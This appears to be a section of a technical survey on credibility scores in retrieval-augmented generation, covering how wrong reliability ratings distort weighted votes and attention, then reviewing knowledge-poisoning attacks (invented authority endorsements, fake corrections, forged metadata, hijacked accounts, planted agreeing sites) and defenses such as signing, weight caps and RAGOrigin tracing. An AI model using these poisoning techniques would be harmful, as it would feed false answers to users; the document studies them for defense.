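Random noise makes scores too high about as often as too low, whatever the source. Even moderate noise causes frequent mistakes when a system compares several passages. In the CrAM tests, GPT-3.5 scored a sound passage above a false one about 80% of the time. At that rate, if the scores of sound and false passages followed two bell curves of equal width, a system scoring four sound passages and one false one would give a sound passage the lowest score for about 44% of questions.

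When a system adds up many scores, noise does less harm than systematic bias, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose five local newspapers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, but a rating list has no information on them and rates them all at 50%, which gives each a log-odds weight of 0. If all five disagree with a national outlet on a yes/no question, and the outlet is correctly rated at 80%, its weight of 1.39 decides the answer, even though the true odds are 256 to 1 in favor of the local papers. If the list had rated some of the local papers 70% and others 90%, the system would easily have sided with them. Local papers are a realistic example, since they fared worst in the background checks that Nichols and colleagues tested.

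The labels that Pan and colleagues took from a retriever are another example of bias. The table compares them with the correct ("golden") labels, which mark supporting evidence, not truthfulness.

| Dataset | CAG-7B, retriever's labels | CAG-7B, correct labels | CAG-13B, retriever's labels | CAG-13B, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.2% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| MuSiQue | 34.0% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% |
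| ASQA | 49.6% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| Average | 46.6% | 61.0% | 50.7% | 61.0% |

Correct labels raised CAG-7B's average by 14.4 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from the two datasets with multi-step questions. The retriever tends to underrate passages for the later steps, and more passages of the same kind would get the same wrong label. The larger model's four-point lead disappears when the labels are correct, which suggests that poor labels affect it less.

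A scorer's errors can also fall mostly in one direction. GLM-4-Flash gave most Wikipedia documents high scores, but its scores for false documents varied widely, and some were as high as those for Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues suggest that parts of the false documents were true, which is plausible, but a system that scores whole documents still gives some false ones high scores. Raising the exclusion threshold enough to remove many of these would also remove many sound documents.

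### Outdated and missing ratings

A source's reliability can change after a sale, a change of editor or a round of layoffs. Suppose a site answered 108 of 120 yes/no checking questions correctly, a reliability of 0.90, and then became no better than a coin toss. After another 120 questions, its combined record would be 168 correct answers out of 240, or 0.70. Its log-odds weight would then be 0.85 when it should be zero. A source that has improved would be underrated in the same way.

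A model that rates passages can also be out of date. Pan and colleagues point out that old information tends to match what a model learned in training, which can lead the model to prefer it. If a health agency withdrew its advice on ibuprofen after the model was trained, a model that rates passages from memory may score the old page high and the correct new one low. Asking the same model several times won't remove this error, because it comes from the model's training date.

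When a rating is missing, the system has to fill in a value, which can affect the other passages too. CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose two sound passages have scores of 9 and 8, a false one has 3, and a fourth has no rating.

| Passage | Score | Rescaled, gap filled with 0 | Rescaled, gap filled with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | 1 | 1 |
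| Sound | 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| False | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unrated | none | 0 | 0.61 |

Replacing a missing score with 0 gives the unrated passage no weight in the selected attention heads and restores a third of the false passage's weight, so it is less cautious than it seems. The average of the known scores works better here, but it would work worse if unrated sources were usually poor. The right value therefore depends on how unrated sources have performed.

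### A reliable source that is wrong on one point

A source's rating can be accurate and still mislead, because a source that is right 83% of the time is wrong on about one question in six. For example, in a simulation by Hwang and colleagues, eight sources answer the question of who is directly elected according to the constitution, and the correct answer in the dataset is "senators". With eight sources, RA-RAG gives each one a weight of 8 times its estimated reliability, minus 1.

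| Source | Estimated reliability | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | judges | 5.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | I don't know | – |
| 3 | 0.43 | president | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.89 | senators | 6.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | I don't know | – |
| 6 | 0.66 | president | 4.28 |
| 7 | 0.51 | president | 3.08 |
| 8 | 0.80 | senators | 5.40 |

The estimate for source 1 is exactly right, but the source's answer is wrong. Two other good sources answer "senators", which wins. If RA-RAG uses only the four most reliable sources that have an answer, the totals are 11.52 for "senators", 5.64 for "judges" and 4.28 for "president".

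The result depends heavily on source 4. If its reliability were wrongly estimated at 0.40, source 7 would replace it among the four, and the vote would lose a correct answer and gain a wrong one. "President" would then win with 7.36, against 5.64 for "judges" and 5.40 for "senators".

Scoring single claims might catch a mistake by a generally reliable source, but in the ReliableRAG tests GLM-4-Flash was much less accurate on single triples than on whole documents.

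### A coin toss with a rating of 90%

One wrong rating can make a weighted vote much worse than a plain one. Suppose three independent sources answer yes/no questions. Sources A and B are each right 70% of the time, and the system knows this. It believes that source C is right 90% of the time, but C is really no better than a coin toss. The log-odds weights are

A and B: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 each, or 1.69 together

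C: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

When A and B agree and C contradicts them, the system follows C. This disagreement occurs either when A and B are right and C is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, or when A and B are wrong and C is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. The system is therefore wrong in 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.045), or 84%, of these cases.

C's weight is larger than the other two weights combined, so the system always gives C's answer and is right 50% of the time. A plain majority vote, which needs no ratings, would be right 70% of the time.

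| C's real reliability | Weighted vote | Plain majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as the system believes | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

Using the rating gains 3.2 points when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, weighting the vote helps on average only when at least 86% of such ratings are right. Other numbers would change this threshold. If A and B were right only 55% of the time, for example, a correct rating for C would gain much more.

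RA-RAG's linear weights would have avoided this mistake. With three sources, C's weight would be 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, and A and B would have 1.1 each, so together they would outvote C by 2.2 to 1.7. But A and B would also win if C really were right 90% of the time, and the system would then lose the 3.2 points.

### How each method fails

The same wrong score causes different problems depending on where the system uses it.

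| Method | Sound passage or source with too low a score | False passage or poor source with too high a score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The model never sees the passage | The passage stays, with nothing to warn the model |
| Reranking | The passage may drop out of the top few | The passage moves up and may displace a sound one |
| Label in the prompt | The model can still read the passage and disagree with the label | The label recommends the passage |
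| Attention scaling | The passage loses influence, and may lose all of it in the selected heads | The passage keeps its influence and gains some from the others |
| Voting | The source's answers count for too little on every question | The source's answers count for too much on every question |

When exclusion or reranking drops a useful passage, nothing in the final prompt shows that it is missing. Pan and colleagues tested a simple form of exclusion that kept only the two passages most similar to the question for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the top five for MuSiQue. ChatGPT's score rose from 33.4% to 39.8% on HotpotQA. It fell from 19.4% to 15.0% on MuSiQue and from 36.8% to 31.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where some questions have more than two useful passages. LLaMA-2-13B improved on all three, perhaps because a weaker model gains more from a shorter prompt than it loses from the missing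 evidence. The filter used relevance scores, but a system that excludes passages for low credibility loses evidence in the same way.

Wrong labels do less damage if the model compares them with the text. When Su and colleagues swapped the high and low trust labels, Qwen3-8B kept most of its verdicts, though it kept fewer after training with labels. The task was fact-checking, and the model could see the evidence. A model may follow labels more closely when the passages give it no reason to prefer one answer.

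Attention scaling makes it harder for the model to override a wrong score. A suppressed passage is still in the prompt, and the unselected heads can attend to it, but the model can't restore the attention in the selected heads.

In a vote, a wrong score for a source affects every question that source answers, while a wrong score for one passage affects only the questions for which the system retrieves it. Voting can still work well when the errors are small. In 21 tests with Llama3-8B, covering three datasets and one to seven bad sources out of nine, Hwang and colleagues compared RA-RAG, which estimates each source's reliability, with a vote that used the true reliabilities. RA-RAG was never more than 0.8 points behind. But its estimates came from about 120 answers per source, and the simulated sources made independent mistakes. If sources copied false claims from each other, their shared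 errors would distort the estimates much more.

### Remedies and their limits

**Coarse levels.** With only three levels, most small scoring errors don't change a passage's level. If scores from 0 to 10 are spread evenly and a scorer rates everything one point too high, only about one passage in five changes level, but each of those moves by a third of the scale. Both of Pan and colleagues' methods for dividing scores into levels can also introduce errors. Splitting the range into three equal parts turns scores of 30, 14, 12 and 10 into one "high" and three "low", because the first score stretches the range. Putting equal numbers of passages in each level makes some "low" even if all of them are good.

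A system can take into account that its ratings may be wrong. Suppose a developer checks a sample of sources rated 90% and finds that one in five is right only half the time. The expected reliability of such a source is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and its weight falls from 2.20 to 1.52. In the example with three sources, A and B would now win, because their combined weight is 1.69. This adjustment requires checked answers from a representative sample of sources, which few developers are likely to have. Asking a model for its confidence takes less work, but a model that misjudges a source may also be confident in that judgment.

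**Shrinking toward equal weights.** Without such a sample, the system can move every weight part of the way toward the average. In the three-source example, moving the weights halfway gives C 1.75 and A and B 1.07 each, so A and B together outweigh C by 2.14 to 1.75. This protects against a single extreme rating but not against a bias that affects many sources. Halfway shrinkage gives the five local newspapers a combined weight of 0.58, still less than the national outlet's 0.81.

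A newspaper may be excellent on local politics and poor on medicine, and a separate rating for each topic would show this. But if a source has 120 checked answers across ten topics, each rating depends on only about 12. For a source that is right 80% of the time, the typical error in the rating rises from 0.04 to 0.12, which may be larger than the real differences between topics. One compromise is to start from the source's overall rating and adjust it for a topic only as answers on that topic accumulate.

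Re-estimating the scores regularly helps with outdated ratings, especially if old answers count for less. A system that uses only a source's latest 30 answers will detect a decline sooner than one that uses the whole record, but its estimate for a source that is right half the time will typically be off by 0.09. Hwang and colleagues suggest, as future work, updating the estimates continuously as new information arrives. Updating doesn't help when the checking method is biased, because each new estimate repeats the error.

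**Showing the conflict.** The system can also report a disagreement instead of giving only one answer. In the three-source example, it calculates odds of 9 to 5.4 in favor of C's answer, a probability of only 62%. A rule that presents both answers whenever this probability is below 75% would alert the user, even though the system's rating of C is wrong. In the local newspapers example, however, the system would give the national outlet's answer a probability of 80%, so the user would get no warning. The system also can't report a conflict if it has already excluded the sources on one side. A user who asks about ibuprofen and sees both answers may be no better able to choose between them than the system was, so the response should at least name the sources and say why they might differ.

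## Forged authority and attacks on credibility signals

An accidental scoring error can fall on any passage. An attacker will try to cause one exactly where it does the most damage, on a false passage that answers a chosen question. The attacker can falsify one of three things:

- **The passage's text.** A forum post states that a health agency has endorsed its advice.
- **The metadata.** The post arrives with the agency's name, a false date or a misleading web address.
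- **The rating behind the score.** The attacker takes over an account that already has a high rating, or sets up many sites that agree with one another so that an automatic method trusts them.

### Authority claims in the text

Suppose the forum post on ibuprofen now opens with the claim that the national health agency confirmed last month that the combination is safe. A rating list scores the post by the forum's address, so the claim doesn't affect the score. It doesn't affect fixed weights for types of source or the reliabilities that RA-RAG estimates in advance either. But a language model that scores passages from their text may give the post a higher score because of the claim. The tests of CrAM and ReliableRAG with estimated scores used such a model, and ConflictRAG uses one to rate each passage's authority.

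One inflated score can also reduce the influence of honest passages. Suppose a model rates the agency page 9, the news story 7 and the forum post 3. CrAM rescales these scores to 1, 0.67 and 0. If the false endorsement lifts the forum post to 8, the rescaled scores become 1, 0 and 0.5. The news story then gets no attention in the selected heads, although the model still rates it 7.

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such claims work on models that receive no credibility scores. Their attack, AuthChain, plants one false document per question. The document covers every part of the question and adds an invented endorsement from an institution, with a recent date. They tested six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3) on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. On average,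 the models gave the attacker's answer to 82% of the questions.

Documents with only the authority claims succeeded for 64%. Chang and colleagues report that this is 10.0 and 18.6 percentage points higher than two earlier attacks. These leads don't measure the effect of authority wording alone, because the documents in the earlier attacks differ in other ways too. On Natural Questions, the authority documents did slightly worse than the stronger of the earlier attacks, probably because they reached the top five results for only 65% of the questions, compared with 97% for that attack.

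A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the wording. It used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. The researchers replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then made a copy of each altered document and added authority claims to it. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer without and with those claims.

| Share of documents that were correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
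|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

When half of the documents were correct, adding authority claims to the false ones raised the average success rate of the attack from 32.2% to 60.9%. GPT-4o resisted plain false documents best, but those with authority claims misled it about as often as they misled GPT-4. When correct documents outnumbered false ones three to one, the plain false documents had almost no effect, but those with authority claims still succeeded for more than 40% of the questions.

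The added text named institutions and gave recent dates, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the gain may also have come from stating the false answer more clearly. Swapping a name in a genuine document can leave contradictions, as Hong and colleagues found with their own altered passages.

Chang and colleagues also tried two defenses against the complete attack. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about each passage, cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 42%. AstuteRAG, which checks passages against the model's memory, lowered the rate to 33%, but accuracy was still about 22 points lower than without an attack.

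### False updates and unknown questions

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) presents the false answer as a correction. Its documents acknowledge the accepted answer, give a made-up reason why it no longer holds, and name several authorities that supposedly accept the new one. This is difficult for a system that checks passages against the model's memory, because a genuine correction has the same form and also contradicts that memory.

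The attack misled four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 61% to 91% of the questions. Changing the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference. The experiment had no version without authorities, and Lu and colleagues say it doesn't establish that such cues cause trust.

The highest success rates also came from very small collections. For Natural Questions, the system searched fewer than 130 sound passages mixed with 100 planted documents, and the attack succeeded for 86% to 91% of the questions. For MS MARCO, which had more than 9,000 sound passages, the attack succeeded for 61% to 63%. The study tested no defenses.

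Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its attack uses likely questions instead of the real ones, and automatically revises a planted document until it ranks well and persuades substitute models. The paper tests the attack on biomedical papers, financial reports and news, with 1,000 trials on each.

The next table shows their results for GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all questions on which the attack succeeded.

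| Defense | Planted document retrieved | Model misled when retrieved | Misled overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Rewording the question | 74.3% | 75.1% | 55.8% |
| Rewriting the retrieved documents | 75.7% | 74.4% | 56.3% |
| Warning the model in the prompt | 75.7% | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Retrieving 20 documents instead of five | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

Retrieving more documents has two effects that cancel out. The model is misled less often when it sees more sound evidence, but a larger selection also includes the planted document more often. The third column shows only the first effect.

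Filters did little better, as GPT-4o mini caught 2.6% of the planted documents when Chen and colleagues asked it to pick them out. The attack was much weaker when one document had to falsify many facts at once, misleading the model on 16% to 19% of all questions. Revising the documents to be more persuasive raised success on retrieved documents from 61% to 78%, but the tests don't show how much of this increase came from authority wording.

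### What the attacks show about credibility scores

These three studies show that a well-written false document can mislead a model that has no information about the document's source. None of them tested a system that uses credibility scores, so they don't show whether the same document would mislead a system that uses a rating list or a vote weighted by reliability. Two studies from earlier sections come closer to testing a false credibility signal.

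| Study | What was false or hostile | Credibility signal in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Text of one document | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Text of one document | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Text of one document | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Command in the top-ranked passage | Search rank |
| Su and colleagues | Trust labels, with high and low swapped | Labels in the prompt |

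Shen and colleagues' system lost accuracy when the hostile passage ranked first but not when it ranked last, and swapping the labels in Su and colleagues' study changed some verdicts. Both results suggest that false signals do harm, but neither study tested an attacker who wrote text to earn a high score.

The tests of CrAM with estimated scores don't fill this gap, because nobody had revised the false passages to fool the scorer. A useful next test would be to run two versions of the same system on AuthChain's documents, one with scores from a model that reads the text and one with scores from a list of publishers. The authority claims should affect only the version that uses the model's scores.

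### False names, dates and domains

When the system copies metadata from the page, whoever wrote the page can easily forge its author, publisher and date fields. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, the forum post on ibuprofen scores 0.33 as user-generated text. If its source type is given as "government", it scores 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.74, which is higher than the real agency page's 0.69.

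Pan and colleagues' minimum rule is harder to defeat with a single false field. A forged recent date can restore an old article's relevance level to 3, but if its source has level 1, the result is still "low", so the attacker has to falsify the source as well.

A false source name can also mislead a model when the prompt shows where each passage came from, since models tend to rely more on official-sounding sources. If RA-RAG files a document under the wrong publisher, the document gets that publisher's weight. Methods that score only the text, including *CrEst*'s comparison of embeddings, aren't affected by false metadata.

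A real web address can be misleading too. If a student uploads a document to a university's website, a system that rates whole domains gives it the university's score.

### Hijacked accounts and planted agreement

An attacker who takes over a trusted account doesn't have to forge anything in the passage, because the name and domain are real and the rating was accurate until the takeover. Every method that scores the publisher is vulnerable to this attack, whether it uses the score for ranking, labels, attention or votes. A model that rates the text without seeing the publisher's name avoids this vulnerability, although the text may still deceive it.

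Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time disagrees with two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. On a yes/no question, its log-odds weight is 2.94 and theirs add up to 2.77, so the system returns its answer. An attacker who controls the first source can therefore make the system return a false answer even when both other sources contradict it.

An attacker can distort the calculation of credibility ratings by planting many sites that agree with each other. Truth discovery, plain votes and *CrEst* are all vulnerable to this. In the earlier example of copied sources, two copies were enough to put a poor source above a good one. A list compiled by people is safer because new sites have no entry, but its protection depends on the score the system gives to unrated sites.

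A patient attacker can also earn a good rating by giving mostly correct answers. A site that correctly answers 119 of the 120 questions used to check it has an estimated reliability of 99%, even if the attacker built it to spread the one false answer. Because reliability is an average, a system can't use it to detect a source that lies about only one subject.

### Which defenses work against which forgeries

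The table compares five defenses. Its entries follow from how each defense works, and this section describes experiments only on tracing.

| Defense | Claims in the text | False metadata | Hijacked account | Planted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata supplied by the system | Stops only imitation labels | Stops fields copied from the page | No effect | No effect |
| Verified origin | Helps only if the system checks the cited institution | Stops false publisher names | No effect | No effect |
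| Limit on each source's weight | Little effect | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Independence check | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if the copying is detectable |
| Tracing afterward | Works after a report | Works after a report | Works after a report | Works after a report |

**Metadata supplied by the system.** The software that fetches a page can record the address it contacted and the time, and use this information instead of the page's claims about its own origin. It should also keep credibility labels in a separate part of the prompt, so that the model doesn't mistake the words "high credibility" in a passage for a label. This separation matters most for models trained to follow such labels. If the system has visited a site before, its records can also show that an old article has been given a new date.

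**Verified origin.** A publisher can sign an article with a secret digital key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the article came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This stops a forum post from passing as an agency page. But a signature doesn't prove that a claim is true, so the forum could validly sign the same post with its false endorsement. Signing may not help with a hijacked account either, because a publishing system that signs articles automatically will also sign the attacker's.

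Verifying a passage's origin is more useful if the system also checks what the passage claims. For the forum post, it could search the agency's own verified site for the supposed announcement. Finding no announcement is only weak evidence of a forgery, since the search may have missed it. Chang and colleagues recommend judging the provenance of the evidence instead of relying on the authority of the statement, but they didn't test this.

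**Limits on weight.** If the system caps every weight at 2.20, the value for a source that is right 90% of the time, the two other sources in the example of the hijacked account can outvote it when they agree, because their combined weight is 2.77. Both are right at the same time on 64% of questions, so the system answers 64% of the attacked questions correctly instead of none. Without an attack, the cap lowers accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.4%.

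Capping the weight of each source does not stop an attacker who controls many sources. Four planted sites, each with an estimated reliability of 70%, have a total weight of 3.39, enough to outvote the two honest sources. The cap would have to apply to the combined weight of all sites that share an owner or an original report, and the system would need to know which sites those are.

**Independence checks.** The copy detection described earlier looks for shared mistakes, so it may miss planted sites that share one false claim but are accurate on every other subject. TrustRAG's filter for near-copies doesn't need a record of mistakes, but varied wording may get past it.

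### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) assume in *Who Taught the Lie?* that some attacks will succeed. Their system, RAGOrigin, takes a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, and looks for the documents that caused the error.

1. It ranks the documents by similarity to the question and divides them into batches, usually of five.
2. It has the model answer from one batch at a time, beginning with the most similar, and stops when half of the batches tested no longer produce the wrong answer.
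3. It gives each document in these batches three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from it.
4. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering method then divides the documents into two groups, and the system flags the group with the higher average.

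For example, if the first batch produces the wrong answer and the second doesn't, the search ends after ten documents. The system needs to look beyond the first batch because other planted documents may rank just below it, and would move up if the system removed only the ones it had used.

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks on five sets of questions, with five planted documents per question. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the sound documents it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Removing the flagged documents reduced the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

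An earlier tracing method, RAGForensics, asks a language model to judge which documents caused the error. It missed 79% of the planted documents in one attack on Natural Questions, because instructions in the documents misled the model examining them. RAGOrigin instead measures how probable each document makes the wrong answer.

RAGOrigin doesn't use credibility scores, so an attacker can't evade it with false names or inflated ratings. But somebody has to notice and report the error first, and a user who trusts a false answer about ibuprofen won't. The method also assumes that reports are honest and that a planted document caused the error. It always divides documents into two groups and labels one as the cause, so a false report could lead an operator to delete sound documents. Zhang and colleagues treat checking whether an attack caused the error as a separate step.

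Deleting an article doesn't change the credibility score of the account that published it. An operator who traces a wrong answer to a hijacked account also has to lower that account's score, or the attacker's next article will start with the same credibility.
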